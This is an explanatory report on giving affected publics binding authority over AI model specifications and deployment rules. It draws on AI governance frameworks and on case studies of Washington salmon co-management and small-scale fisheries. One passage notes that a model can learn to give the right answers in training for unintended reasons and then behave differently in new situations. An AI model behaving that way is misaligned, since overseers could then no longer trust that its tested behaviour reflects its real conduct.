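# Giving affected publics binding authority over how AI systems behave

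## What binding authority means and who writes the rules for AI now

Companies that train AI models also write the rules for how those models behave. They decide whether a chatbot will draft a business plan for a tobacco company, how it should talk with teenagers, and which uses they will allow during an election campaign. These choices affect many people who had no part in them, including some who have never used a chatbot. In recent years, several companies have asked members of the public for their views but kept the final decision.

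The affected public of an AI system is everyone whose life the system's behaviour changes, whether or not they use it. This public has binding authority when it can make a decision that the developer (the company that trains the model) or a government must carry out and cannot overrule at will. It has only advisory input when the decision-maker collects its views but is free to ignore them. Advice can be very influential and binding authority can be very narrow, so the difference is clearest when the public and the company disagree.

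*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) collects three standard arguments for democratic decisions: they make the use of power legitimate, they respect people's equality and protect them from domination, and they involve a large group, which may notice things that a few people miss. Good public advice could supply the knowledge, and perhaps some of the legitimacy, if decision-makers honestly heeded it. It would protect people much less from domination, because those who can only advise still depend on the goodwill of whoever decides. The case for binding authority rather than better consultation therefore rests mostly on protection from domination. Fishers, forest villagers and employees have all held binding authority over stronger institutions, though some have since lost it.

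### Model specifications and deployment rules

A model specification is the document in which a developer sets out how its AI model should behave. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls its own a constitution. Each company uses its document in training to describe the behaviour it is aiming for.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help with a business plan for a new tobacco company. The model should supply the plan, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model first lectures the user on the need to justify the venture ethically. OpenAI uses this example to illustrate intellectual freedom and not judging users, and plenty of people would agree with the rule. But the rule also affects future smokers and their families, who are not in the conversation.

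The Model Spec contains hard rules and defaults. Hard rules apply whatever the user asks for, so the model refuses to help anyone make a bomb. A default holds until someone asks for something else. For example, the model normally avoids being abusive, but it will roast a user who asks for that. OpenAI keeps the hard rules relatively few to leave people as free as it thinks safety allows.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) prefers to cultivate good values in the model and explain the company's reasons to it. It keeps only a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as giving "significant uplift to a bioweapons attack". It acknowledges that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify. This matters to outsiders who hope to hold the company to a decision, because it is much easier to show that a model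 broke a rule than that it showed poor judgement.

A deployment rule governs where, for whom and under what limits people may use an AI system. For example, Anthropic's usage policy includes election integrity policies, which are meant to prevent election-related abuse of Claude. Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week and reported in *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) that requests violating these policies appeared in about 0.002% of them. The same company wrote the rules, looked for violations and published the figure. Organisations that use AI systems also write deployment rules. A hospital, for instance, might let its staff draft discharge letters with a model but forbid them to rank patients for surgery with it.

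A public that controlled only the specification could win a change in the text and still not see it in deployed systems. OpenAI points out that the Spec describes the model and not the whole product, which also includes memory, monitoring and other layers. Anthropic's constitution applies to its general-access models, but the company also has specialised models that do not fully fit it. Even where a specification applies, a binding decision can change the wording without changing the model's behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training lags behind the wording and partly because a model can learn to give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

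### Who writes and changes the specifications

Any OpenAI employee may comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. Dozens of people have written parts of it. The company also reads outside criticism and has changed rules in response. It revises the document often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) records a revision on 18 August 2026 that covered, among other things, how the model should relate to teenagers. Ten weeks later, the company reorganised the whole document around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists them: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

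In that October revision, OpenAI moved its principle on side effects (the unintended consequences of a model's actions while it carries out a task) from the top level of authority, which no user can override, to a level that users can override, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The practical effect may be small, but OpenAI needed nobody else's consent, and the Spec is the only source of instructions at the top level. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that after publication the company asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck, and that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September.

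OpenAI is open about this division of powers. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, businesses that build applications on the model direct those applications within the boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Most of the rules are defaults that people can change for themselves, which arguably gives the public a good deal of power already and may be all anyone needs for tone, format or point of view. But users can change these defaults only in their own conversations, so the people who may one day smoke the tobacco company's cigarettes can't steer the model when its founder uses it.

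Anthropic published its current constitution on 21 January 2026. In August, the political theorist Hélène Landemore objected in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team had written it with input from the model and a handful of outside experts, but none from the tens of millions of people who talk to Claude. Anthropic's acknowledgements support her main point, but they show that outsiders and the model were more involved than she suggests. Amanda Askell wrote most of the text, Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, and Chris Olah drafted much of the material on Claude's nature. Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky are the other named human authors. More than thirty other employees and sixteen named outsiders, including a bishop and a priest, gave feedback, and Claude models in many cases supplied first drafts. The acknowledgements mention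 no public consultation, although Anthropic had consulted about 1,000 Americans on constitutional principles in 2023.

Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority on Claude's character, overriding any guidance that conflicts with it, and expects to revise it in important ways. In the constitution, Askell and colleagues distinguish "principals", whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from third parties, whose interests it should give weight to. Businesses and users are principals. A job applicant whose application an employer sorts with Claude is a third party, so Claude should consider the applicant's interests, but the applicant cannot give it instructions.

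OpenAI and Anthropic have both placed their specifications in the public domain, so anyone may copy, criticise or rewrite them. OpenAI announced this for its Model Spec in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). Rewriting a copy does not change how ChatGPT or Claude behaves. Ovadya and colleagues warn that people in the industry often use "democratisation" to mean open access to AI rather than a share in decisions about it.

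### Who counts as affected

A maxim from Roman law holds that what touches all must be approved by all. Robert Dahl gave the idea its modern form in *After the Revolution?* (1970), arguing that people affected by a decision should have a share in making it. He called this the principle of affected interests, though political theorists now usually call it the all-affected principle. The principle is appealing because it explains why a town downwind of a factory across the border should have a say about the chimney, and why strangers shouldn't have a say in whom you marry. Applied to AI, it rules out an electorate made up only of users.

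But it rules out almost nobody. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, by Landemore's figures, and Google's Gemini and Meta AI had each reached roughly the same size. AI also affects people who receive emails, sit exams or apply for jobs in which someone else has used a model, so nearly everyone is affected, though very unequally. A change in a chatbot's rules on medical advice could be serious for someone with no doctor within reach, while someone who uses it to polish letters would hardly notice.

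Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that nobody can draw up the electorate before the vote, because whom a decision affects depends on what the decision is. Read consistently, the principle ends up giving nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. With equal votes, the barely affected would then outvote the heavily affected. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, make a related point that when companies poll their users, a threat that falls mostly on a marginalised group may never win a majority's attention. Choosing a panel by lottery to mirror the population, a common way to handle large numbers, does not help much here, because if one person in a hundred bears most of the harm from a rule, a panel of a hundred will have about one such member.

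Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people should have power in proportion to their stake in a decision. This rule fits the unequal effects of AI much better than equal votes do. But somebody has to measure the stakes, and doing so gives that person a good deal of power.

No formula determines who belongs to the affected public, but the question is easier to answer for one rule at a time. Cohen and Suzor note that the public of a general-purpose model keeps shifting as new uses and effects appear, and that participants often lack both the mandate and the knowledge to speak for those who are absent. They also hold that different decisions should be open to different publics, and to different degrees. ChatGPT's affected public is nearly all of humanity, but a rule about how a model responds to teenagers in distress, or how landlords may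 use it to screen tenants, mainly affects a smaller group whose members can be found.

### From advice to binding decisions

Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation in American federal programmes for cities, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* in 1969. Her ladder has eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win people over or adjust their attitudes. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people hear and may be heard, but cannot make officials act on what they say. People hold power only on the top three rungs. In a partnership they negotiate decisions with officials, under delegated power they have the dominant say over a plan or programme, and under citizen control they run it.

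Arnstein called informing, consultation and placation degrees of tokenism. Placation is the easiest of the three to mistake for power because citizens get seats on a committee and can advise indefinitely, but officials keep the "right to judge the legitimacy or feasibility" of the advice. Cohen and Suzor apply that phrase to today's AI companies.

This report uses "tokenism" in a somewhat narrower sense, to mean participation that looks like shared power but leaves the decision with whoever already held it. For example, a developer engages in tokenism if it gives people seats and votes and then does what it would have done anyway. If it asks for comments and says plainly that it will decide by itself, it is collecting advisory input.

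In co-management, a government and the users of a fishery or forest share the power to manage it. This should count as a partnership on Arnstein's ladder, but governments have used the label both for agreements under which neither side can act without the other and for what are really just regular meetings.

The ladder measures how much power people have, but it does not separate the power to decide a question from the power to raise it. Ovadya and colleagues designed their Democracy Levels with such distinctions in mind. They took the idea from the scale for self-driving cars, on which control passes in steps from the driver to the machine. In the Democracy Levels, control passes from a single authority, such as a developer, to a democratic process, which they define as one where participants have a kind of equality at an essential stage. Each level above L0 transfers one more task to that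 process. Their running example is a set of rules on how AI systems may persuade people.

| Level | Job handed over | What happens to the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The developer writes them. |
| L1 | Informing | When the developer chooses, a democratic process recommends rules, and the developer interprets the recommendations as it wishes. |
| L2 | Specifying | The process writes rules that are ready to use. They take effect unless the developer amends or vetoes them by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance. |
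| L3 | Deciding | The process writes the rules and the developer has no veto, unless a procedure fixed in advance finds them infeasible. |
| L4 | Initiating | A condition fixed in advance, such as the planned deployment of a model, starts a binding process automatically. |
| L5 | Setting the rules of the process | Democratic bodies that check one another also decide when and how such processes run. |

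By these definitions, ordinary revisions of the Model Spec and Claude's constitution are at L0, because a feedback form is not a democratic process, even if staff read the responses carefully. The public consultations that both companies have run are at about L1.

Binding authority begins at L3, though the border with L2 is less sharp than the table suggests. A developer at L2 might be allowed to veto a rule only on safety grounds. This comes close to binding authority if an independent judge decides whether those grounds apply, because the developer then cannot overrule the public at will. If the developer decides for itself, the public is back at placation. The exception for infeasible decisions at L3 raises the same worry. A panel might order that a model must never flatter its users, and the company might reply that no known training method can achieve this. The company might be right,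 but it knows far more about its own training than the panel does, so the exception stays narrow only to the extent that someone else can check the claim.

A level also applies to one matter at a time. Ovadya and colleagues allow for a developer that takes its release decisions at L2 and its specification at L4, or that accepts decisions as binding for only two years. Meta accepts its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts but decides its general policies itself. A high level over a trivial matter may be worth less to people than good advice on an important one. Ovadya and colleagues also caution that a higher level is not always better, because a binding process with uninformed or unrepresentative participants commits everyone to a poor decision. They therefore separately assess the quality of the process, the developer's ability to bind itself by legal or technical means, and the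 public's trust in the arrangement.

The drawback of that separation is that the level shows which jobs the public has but little about how firmly it holds them. Two companies might both be at L4, one because a statute requires it and the other because its chief executive promised it.

### Five questions for any arrangement

These questions apply equally to a fishery, a forest, a workplace and an AI model.

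1. Who sets the agenda? A developer can keep a public body busy with small matters. Cohen and Suzor describe how AI companies tend to consult on single components, such as an interface or one particular policy, and seldom on what to build in the first place.

2. Who can veto a decision? Formal vetoes are the easy ones to find. A finding that something is infeasible, a long delay or a missing budget can do the same work.

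3. Who can revoke the power? What a company grants by its own resolution it can usually take back by another. A right that rests on a statute, a treaty or a contract takes somebody else's consent to remove.

4. Who enforces the decision? An outside enforcer is a court, regulator or arbitrator that can compel the stronger party to keep to it. For AI models the enforcer also needs a way to test behaviour, because a company can adopt the wording that the public chose and still release a model that does not follow it.

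5. Who counts as affected, and who decides that? A developer that picks the participants can give them real authority and still have a fair idea of what they will decide.

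## Salmon in Washington State, where a court made tribes joint managers

Every year, Washington State and twenty Indian tribes decide together how many salmon people may catch in Puget Sound and along the state's coast. If they disagree, the state cannot just go ahead with its own plan, because either side can take the dispute to a federal judge. In the 1960s, state officers were still arresting tribal members for fishing in some of the same waters.

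### What the treaties promised

In 1854 and 1855, Isaac Stevens, the governor of Washington Territory, negotiated treaties in which the tribes gave up most of their land. They kept the right to take fish at their "usual and accustomed grounds and stations", "in common with all citizens of the Territory". Stevens's interpreter explained this in Chinook Jargon, a trading language of about three hundred words that could hardly convey the finer points of property law. The wording made little difference at first, because salmon were abundant and tribal fishers caught most of them, including most of what the settlers ate.

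Canning changed this towards the end of the century. Non-tribal fishers set traps and nets that caught the salmon before they reached the tribes' fishing places, and state regulations often favoured the newcomers. *The Legacy of United States v. Washington* (Parker, Rucker and Nickerson, 2016) puts the tribes' share at about 6% of the commercial catch from 1950 to 1973. The U.S. Supreme Court cited a figure of about 2% of all salmon and trout caught in the treaty area in 1974. By the 1960s the runs were badly depleted. The journalist Richard Arlin Walker recounts that state officials and non-Native fishers blamed Native Americans, who were 1% of the state's population. The authorities' efforts to restrict Native American fishing were often violent.

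The state argued that the treaties gave tribal members much the same opportunity to fish as everyone else. On the Puyallup River, for example, Washington had banned all commercial net fishing for steelhead, a sea-going trout. The ban applied to everybody, but tribal fishers relied on nets, while the state's 145,000 licensed anglers used hook and line and would have caught most of the fish. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1973. Giving everyone an equal vote can similarly fail a minority that is heavily affected by the decision.

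### The 1974 ruling and the resistance to it

In 1970 the federal government sued the state on behalf of seven tribes, and seven more had joined by the time of the ruling. The tribes argued that they were entitled to as many fish as they needed. The federal government proposed half the catch or the tribes' needs, whichever was less, and the state's Department of Fisheries eventually offered a third. The state's Game Department, which managed steelhead, thought the treaties guaranteed no share. Both departments also denied that certain tribes had treaty rights, which would have left fewer tribes with a claim.

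In *United States v. Washington*, Judge George Boldt (1974) rejected those denials and read "in common with" as sharing equally. Each side could take up to half of the harvestable fish, those not needed for spawning. If 100,000 salmon return to a river and 60,000 of them need to spawn, 40,000 are harvestable and each side may take 20,000. Boldt also held that the tribes had a right to fish off their reservations, while other residents had only a privilege that the state could limit or withdraw. He recognised the tribes' authority to manage their own fishing, which gave them a role in running the fishery as well as a share of the catch.

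The Department of Fisheries wrote regulations to protect the tribal share, but non-tribal fishers challenged them in the state courts. In 1977 the Washington Supreme Court held that the department could not comply with Boldt's order. The Game Department refused to comply. Boats ran over tribal nets, fights broke out and people began carrying guns, according to the Everett Herald's *Landmark salmon decision left a legacy of science* (2014).

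Boldt responded by taking over much of the management. He supervised the parts of the fishery that affected treaty rights, with help from federal prosecutors and law enforcement agencies, and he issued orders against individual fishermen who had not been parties to the case. The federal appeals court wrote that, apart from some desegregation cases, he had faced the century's "most concerted official and private efforts to frustrate a decree" of a federal court.

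In 1979 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld most of the ruling by six votes to three. It held that the tribes could claim what they needed for a moderate living, up to half the catch, but were not guaranteed half. It also counted fish caught on reservations or for ceremonies towards their share, which Boldt had not done. It upheld Boldt almost entirely on enforcement, ruling that a federal court could order the state's agencies to prepare rules that implemented the decision, even if state law gave them no such power, and could run the fishery directly if the agencies would not cooperate.

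Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, thought the treaties had promised only access to the fishing places. He also objected that commercial fishermen would bear nearly the whole cost of making up for a disadvantage that had benefited many other people. This objection has some merit even if the majority read the treaties correctly. Governments partly addressed it by freezing the number of non-tribal licences and, between 1981 and 2001, buying about 1,500 vessels from non-tribal owners.

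According to Parker and colleagues' figures, the tribal catch first reached half of the total in 1980 and effectively stayed there after 1982. The number of tribal fishers rose from 1,109 in 1975 to 3,014 in 1982. The tribes got the share they had won six years after their court victory, and only after a judge had run the fishery for several of those years over the state's opposition.

Boldt noted that Congress could still limit the tribes' right. In the early 1960s, Congress had considered and rejected three proposals to end their treaty fishing rights. But the state, which competes with the tribes for the fish, cannot remove the right by itself.

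### How the two sides set a season

The process for setting salmon seasons is called North of Falcon, after a cape in Oregon that marks the southern edge of the waters concerned. State and tribal biologists first estimate how many fish will return to each river, and public meetings follow. For the 2026–27 season, the state scheduled a forecast meeting on 27 February and more than a dozen meetings over the following two months, according to The Daily World's *WDFW invites participation in salmon season-setting process* (2026). Anglers and other members of the public can give their views at these meetings, but their input is only advisory. The tribes have binding authority because they negotiate with the state as governments and the state needs their agreement.

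Salmon caught at sea never reach the rivers, so the state and the tribes also have to keep track of the ocean fisheries. State and tribal representatives sit on the Pacific Fishery Management Council, which sets seasons in federal waters from three to 200 miles offshore. The co-managers tentatively settled the 2026–27 seasons at the council's meeting in Portland on 12 April (FISHBIO, *Washington recreational salmon fishing seasons tentatively set for 2026-2027*, 2026).

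The results go into a List of Agreed Fisheries. The Washington Department of Fish and Wildlife's list for 2025–26, dated 13 May 2025, is organized by region, ties the fisheries to particular runs of a computer model for Chinook and coho salmon, and attaches separate agreements on matters such as chum salmon in Hood Canal. The state then has to put its part of the agreement into regulations. In 2026, for example, it used an emergency rule, *WSR 26-11-044* in the Washington State Register (2026), to open sport fishing near the Tulalip reservation "as agreed to" in the North of Falcon talks. Because forecasts are often wrong, both sides monitor the catch once fishing starts and can adjust it.

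Much of this rests on a plan for Puget Sound that the state negotiated with seventeen tribes. Judge Walter Craig's *Order Adopting Puget Sound Salmon Management Plan* (1985) made the plan a court order, so a party that broke the agreement would also be disobeying the court. Changing the plan requires every party's signature or a court order.

The plan sets the maximum harvest rate for each run at (S − E)/S, where S is the number of fish returning and E is the number that should spawn. In the example of the 100,000 salmon, the rate is 40%. Where several runs swim through the same waters, the lowest rate applies to all of them unless the affected parties agree otherwise. If one run could sustain a 40% harvest and another only 10%, the limit for both is 10%.

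The plan also has a repayment rule that can keep ordinary mistakes out of court. If one side exceeds its share by more than 5% of the two sides' combined total, the other gets the missing fish back in later seasons without having to file a claim. Each year's repayment must be at least 15% of the debtor's share for that year or a quarter of the original deficit, whichever is greater.

### Who counts the fish

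Joint management would be worth little to the tribes if they had to trust the state's count of the fish. In the first years after the ruling, Boldt relied on a neutral technical adviser, the fisheries scientist Richard Whitney. In an interview in *The Boldt Decision* (Winkel, 2010), Whitney described a hearing at which the tribes claimed that the state had denied them their half of the coho. Their lawyers questioned a state official at length without success. Whitney suggested asking how many coho were entering Puget Sound, how many the non-tribal fishery had already caught, and how many needed to spawn.

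Nobody wanted to ask the questions. The tribes' lawyers feared that the answers would make the state look good, the state's representative had his own reasons, and the federal lawyer did not want to offend the tribes. Whitney asked the questions himself. The numbers showed that there were still enough fish to harvest, and Boldt accepted Whitney's recommendation that the tribes be able to take their 50%. This is only one anecdote, and Whitney, who tells it, is the person it flatters most, but it shows why a court might want an expert who works for neither side.

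The 1985 plan then gave all the parties access to the same data, in the same form, at the same time and at similar cost. Equal access helps only those who can analyse the data, and the tribes built up that ability themselves. They set up the Northwest Indian Fisheries Commission in 1974 to coordinate their management, and every treaty tribe now has its own natural resources department. When the state's biologists forecast a poor run, the tribes' biologists can check the forecast. The public would need similar access and expertise to judge an AI developer's claim that a rule was infeasible.

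### When they disagree

Under the 1985 plan, senior officials from the two sides first tried to settle a dispute themselves, with a mediator if either wanted one. If mediation failed on a question of policy or law, either side could go to court. Technical disputes, such as how many fish a river needed for spawning, went first to a Fisheries Advisory Board chaired by a neutral expert. The board's decision was binding unless a court or a later settlement replaced it.

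Salmon can pass through a fishing area in a few weeks, so a slow procedure would have favoured whoever was already catching them. The plan required someone to be available during the season to chair the board at 24 hours' notice or less. The board's decisions during the season applied only to that season and set no precedent, which presumably made them easier for the losing side to accept.

Under the parties' agreement, the procedure would expire at the end of 1986 unless all of them asked the court to extend or modify it. If it expired, the court's older rules for the board would return automatically, so neither side could escape review just by refusing to renew the agreement. The federal court has kept jurisdiction over the case since 1974. *Salmon and Steelhead Fisheries on the West Coast*, a page by the federal agency NOAA Fisheries, describes the state and the twenty tribes as managing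 the fish under that continuing jurisdiction. The tribes can bring a new dispute to the existing case without having to establish their rights again.

In 2016 the co-managers expected very few coho. They missed their usual deadline and needed several more weeks of talks to reach a deal in late May. Fishing in Puget Sound needs federal permission because some of its salmon are protected under the Endangered Species Act. The state and the tribes normally seek this permission together, but that year the tribes had applied on their own. Winters (2016), in *State and tribes agree on fishing season; plan still awaits federal approval*, reported that tribal fishers were already catching the season's first salmon while other anglers held protests. Puget Sound's marine areas were still closed to sport fishing for salmon, and many rivers were closed to all sport fishing.

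In an ordinary consultation, the authority can do what it likes if the talks fail. Here, failed talks seem to have hurt the state's own anglers more than they hurt the tribes, which gave the state a strong reason to keep negotiating. The tribes' bargaining position depended partly on the treaties and partly on a federal agency willing to consider their application separately.

### Half of a smaller catch

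The ruling was a clear success on the issue the tribes sued over, their share of the catch. But George Walter, who manages the Nisqually Tribe's environmental programme, wrote in The Jolt News in February 2024 that the state's total salmon harvests had fallen by 80% in ten years. The tribe's fishery on the Nisqually River was open for 105 days in 1987, but in some recent years it has been open for as few as eight.

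Walter gives no source for the 80%, and it is probably best treated as a rough figure, since catches vary a lot from year to year. Pink salmon, for instance, return to Washington mainly in odd-numbered years. But there is little doubt that catches have declined. Parker and colleagues found that both the number of salmon caught and their value had fallen over several decades. Non-tribal commercial fishing has almost disappeared from the state's inland waters, according to Cascadia Daily News' *Salmon management 50 years after the Boldt Decision focuses on survival*.

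This doesn't show that joint management failed. The runs had been shrinking since about 1913, and a smaller harvest is partly what careful managers should produce when fish are scarce. In 2025, for example, the co-managers set seasons around continued low returns of some Puget Sound Chinook, and in 2026 they shortened some summer Chinook seasons again. Walker suggests that without Boldt's ruling there might be no salmon left. Nobody can test that, because we can't observe how Puget Sound would have fared if the state had managed it alone. A single fishery backed by treaties and a federal court is also a poor guide to how co-management performs on average across countries.

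The ruling had economic weaknesses. It left the tribes to divide their half among themselves, though their fishing areas overlap and the fish swim through them in sequence. The Makah, near the ocean, can fish many runs first, and the Squaxin Island Tribe, at the southern end of the Sound, gets the last chance. Parker and colleagues argue that the resulting race between tribes wasted much of the money the ruling could have brought them. Shellfish made up for some of the loss. In 1994 another federal judge, Edward Rafeedie, extended the half share to shellfish, and by 2009 Washington's shellfish catch was worth about $154 million, compared with $21 million for salmon.

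Walter blames the decline mainly on lost habitat, including the effects of new building, roads, polluted runoff and climate change. The Washington Department of Fish and Wildlife also names the loss of river and estuary habitat as one of the key reasons, so this is not only the view of a tribal employee, who might be expected to look for causes other than fishing. The co-managers can stop people from catching salmon, but they can't use fishing rules to cool a stream or remove a dam. A public that controlled only a model specification would have much the same problem.

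### Extending the right to habitat

The tribes raised this problem in their original case, which included claims that the state had damaged the fishery by allowing logging, pollution and obstructions in the streams. The parties agreed to leave those claims for a later trial. In *United States v. State of Washington* in 1980, Judge William Orrick ruled that the state had a duty not to degrade habitat so far that the tribes could no longer make a moderate living from fishing. The appeals court set aside this broad declaration in 1985 and held that the state's duties would depend on the facts of each case. The parties had this part of the lawsuit dismissed in 1993 but kept the right to raise the issue again.

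In 2001 twenty-one tribes, joined by the federal government, returned to court with a much narrower claim about culverts, the pipes that carry streams under roads. A badly designed culvert can stop salmon from reaching miles of spawning ground, and the state owned a great many. With culverts, unlike habitat loss in general, the tribes could show who was responsible and ask for a remedy that a judge could order. Judge Ricardo Martinez ruled in 2007 that the state's barrier culverts violated the treaties by reducing the number of fish available to the tribes. In 2013 he ordered the state to replace them faster, many by 2030. The Supreme Court divided four to four in 2018, which left his order in force but set no national precedent.

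In June 2026 the state was preparing to replace four fish barriers on State Route 16 at an estimated cost of $120 million to $140 million, or at least $30 million each, as the Seattle Daily Journal of Commerce's *$140M job to remove culverts* (2026) reported. An annual agreement on fishing seasons could not have forced the state to spend that much. But the court's order covers only state-owned culverts, and private landowners, cities and dam operators can block or spoil a stream just as effectively.

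The tribes work on those other causes where they can. The Nisqually Tribe leads salmon recovery planning in its own watershed and has worked with partners to protect nearly 80% of the river's shoreline. In July 2026 the Swinomish and Squaxin Island tribes sued over the Trump administration's reinterpretation of the Endangered Species Act, according to OPB's *Washington tribes sue to save endangered species habitats nationwide* (2026). *Seattle's dams blocked Canadian salmon. That could finally change* (Moskowitz, 2026) reported in October that a new agreement on the Skagit River requires Seattle's electricity utility to plan a way for fish to get past three of its dams. The utility has so far committed only to a plan, and salmon still can't get past the dams.

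## Small-scale fisheries across many countries

Few fishers are backed by a treaty or a federal judge. Small-scale fisheries employ about 90% of the world's fishers and land about 40% of the catch (Smallhorn-West, Cohen and colleagues, 2022, *Linking small-scale fisheries co-management to U.N. Sustainable Development Goals*). Many governments now manage these fisheries jointly with local people, an arrangement called co-management. In July 2026 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) described co-management as "a viable solution to conserve fisheries over time" on its page *Smart Fisheries Co-Management (SFC)*.

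Studies that each compare dozens of cases suggest that sharing management with fishers usually goes fairly well. It is much less clear whether fishers who hold real authority do better than those whom officials only consult.

### How often co-management succeeds

In 2011 Nicolas Gutiérrez, Ray Hilborn and Omar Defeo published a study in *Nature* of 130 co-managed fisheries in 44 countries. They drew on scientific papers, reports by governments and other organisations, and interviews. They scored each fishery on eight outcomes, including community empowerment, the abundance of fish and the price of the catch. About 40% of the fisheries scored positively on six or more outcomes, 25% on four or five, 18% on two or three, and 17% on one or none, according to the University of Washington's release, *Co-management holds promise of sustainable fisheries worldwide* (2011).

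The overall result looks even better in the review by d’Armengol, Prieto Castillo and colleagues (2018), *A systematic review of co-managed small-scale fisheries*. They screened 626 publications and kept 67, which described 91 cases in 37 countries. They classed 76% of the cases as positive, 17% as mixed and 7% as failures.

A case needed only one good outcome to count as positive, though. Researchers reported on the process of management, such as who took part and whether people obeyed the rules, in 88 of the 91 cases. They reported on the state of the fish or their habitat in only 40 cases, and on catches, incomes and similar matters in 39. Participation improved in 67 of the 71 cases with information about it, as one would expect, since co-management means bringing fishers into management.

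Compliance is a better test, because people can attend meetings and still ignore the rules. It rose in 34 of the 48 cases with information and fell in four. Fish became more abundant in 20 of 29 cases, catches rose in 16 of 24, and incomes rose in 14 of 17. These are good results, but for each of the last three measures, most of the 91 cases have no information.

### Whether the fish recovered

Evans, Cherrett and Pemsl (2011), in *Assessing the impact of fisheries co-management interventions in developing countries*, reviewed 204 potential cases but found few usable assessments of impact, leaving 29 case studies covering 90 sites. The original researchers had used 52 different indicators, so Evans and colleagues coded how each had changed over time. Overall, both the management process and its results had improved. But much of the data came from the Philippines, and without those studies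 they could make few generalisations. The evaluation organisation 3ie gives the review a confidence rating of "low" in its Food Systems and Nutrition Evidence Gap Map.

A later study used the same approach on a larger set of cases and reached a less comfortable result. Whitehouse and Fowler (2018), in *Meta-analysis reveals that fisheries co-management alters socio-economic outcomes*, coded 43 cases. An improvement scored 1, or 2 if it was statistically significant, and a decline scored −1 or −2. For 17 of the cases they had enough data to calculate a response ratio as well:

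RR = average after co-management ÷ average before it

Some studies had no data from before co-management, so Whitehouse and Fowler divided the average at the co-managed site by the average at a comparison site. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If fishers rated their control over the fishery at 4 out of 10 before co-management and 6 afterwards, the ratio would be 1.5. Whitehouse and Fowler then averaged the ratios, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

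On a scale where 1 means no change, fishers' control over the resource was 1.48, compliance 1.43, influence over decisions 1.37 and participation 1.35. Conflict, household income and access to the fishery showed no clear change. The health of the fish stock was about a fifth worse, at 0.79, whereas Evans and colleagues had found an improvement.

There are several reasons to doubt the apparent finding that fishers had gained more say over a shrinking resource. The state of the resource was judged from the fishers' own impressions of how many fish there were and what condition they were in, and most of the cases behind this measure came from the Philippines. In the larger set of 43 cases, the reports were almost evenly divided, with 11 declines and nine improvements. Governments also often turn to co-management as a last resort, when stocks may already be falling.

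Whitehouse and Fowler suggest that some stocks had not had time to recover, because none of the arrangements was more than about ten years old. This is plausible for slow-growing species, but their test found no relationship between an arrangement's age and its results. These findings don't justify concluding that co-management harms fish, or promising a government that it will restore stocks.

In more recent reviews, the evidence is somewhat more encouraging for fish stocks, but not for what fishers gain from them. Smallhorn-West and colleagues examined 58 studies from the Pacific islands and found good evidence that co-management can secure fishers' access rights and improve stocks, especially inside areas closed to fishing, but little evidence that it improved livelihoods or diets. Only one study, of sea cucumbers in New Caledonia, followed the whole chain from more animals to bigger catches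 to higher earnings. Stock recoveries are also hard to attribute to local authority, because a reef closed to fishing can recover no matter who closed it.

*Characteristics and performance of fisheries co-management in Asia* (Cohen, Fernando and colleagues, 2020) covers co-management in Bangladesh, Cambodia, the Philippines and Sri Lanka. The trend was generally positive, but fishers' experiences varied a lot from year to year, and wider forces affected fish and livelihoods as much as co-management did. The salmon managers in Washington had the same problem with habitat loss.

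### How much power the fishers had

Many researchers classify co-management using a scale that Sevaly Sen and Jesper Raakjær Nielsen published in 1996. It runs from arrangements in which the government does nearly everything to those in which it hands authority to the fishers. D'Armengol and colleagues could identify the type of co-management in 48 of their 91 cases.

| Type | Who decides | Cases |
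|---|---|---|
| Instructive | The government, with minimal collaboration | 2 |
| Consultative | The government, after asking the fishers | 9 |
| Cooperative | The government and the fishers as equals, at least in theory | 17 |
| Advisory | The fishers, whose decisions the government endorses | 16 |
| Informative | The fishers, who need only legal backing from the government | 4 |

On Sen and Nielsen's scale, fishers in an "advisory" arrangement have more power than equal partners do, because they make decisions that officials then endorse. Elsewhere in this report, "advisory" has its usual meaning of advice that a decision-maker can ignore. The fishers' decisions are binding if officials must endorse them, but if officials can refuse whenever they dislike a decision, the fishers have much less power than the scale implies.

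If the descriptions are accurate, fishers had at least an equal share of the power in 37 of the 48 cases. The other 11 were consultative or instructive, a small group to compare with the rest, particularly when most of the cases lack data on most outcomes. D'Armengol and colleagues tested whether many features of the fisheries predicted their results, and they do not single out the type of power-sharing as a predictor.

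Whitehouse and Fowler had even less to compare, since they listed only two of their 43 cases as consultative, one in Brazil and one in Scotland. They had hoped to examine whether results depended on how much control the government had given up, but the original studies described this too inconsistently to include in the statistics. They noticed that in the more successful arrangements, either the community was in charge and the government gave the community's rules legal force, or the two shared control equally. This fits the view that giving communities authority works better than consulting them, but it comes from an informal look at the cases.

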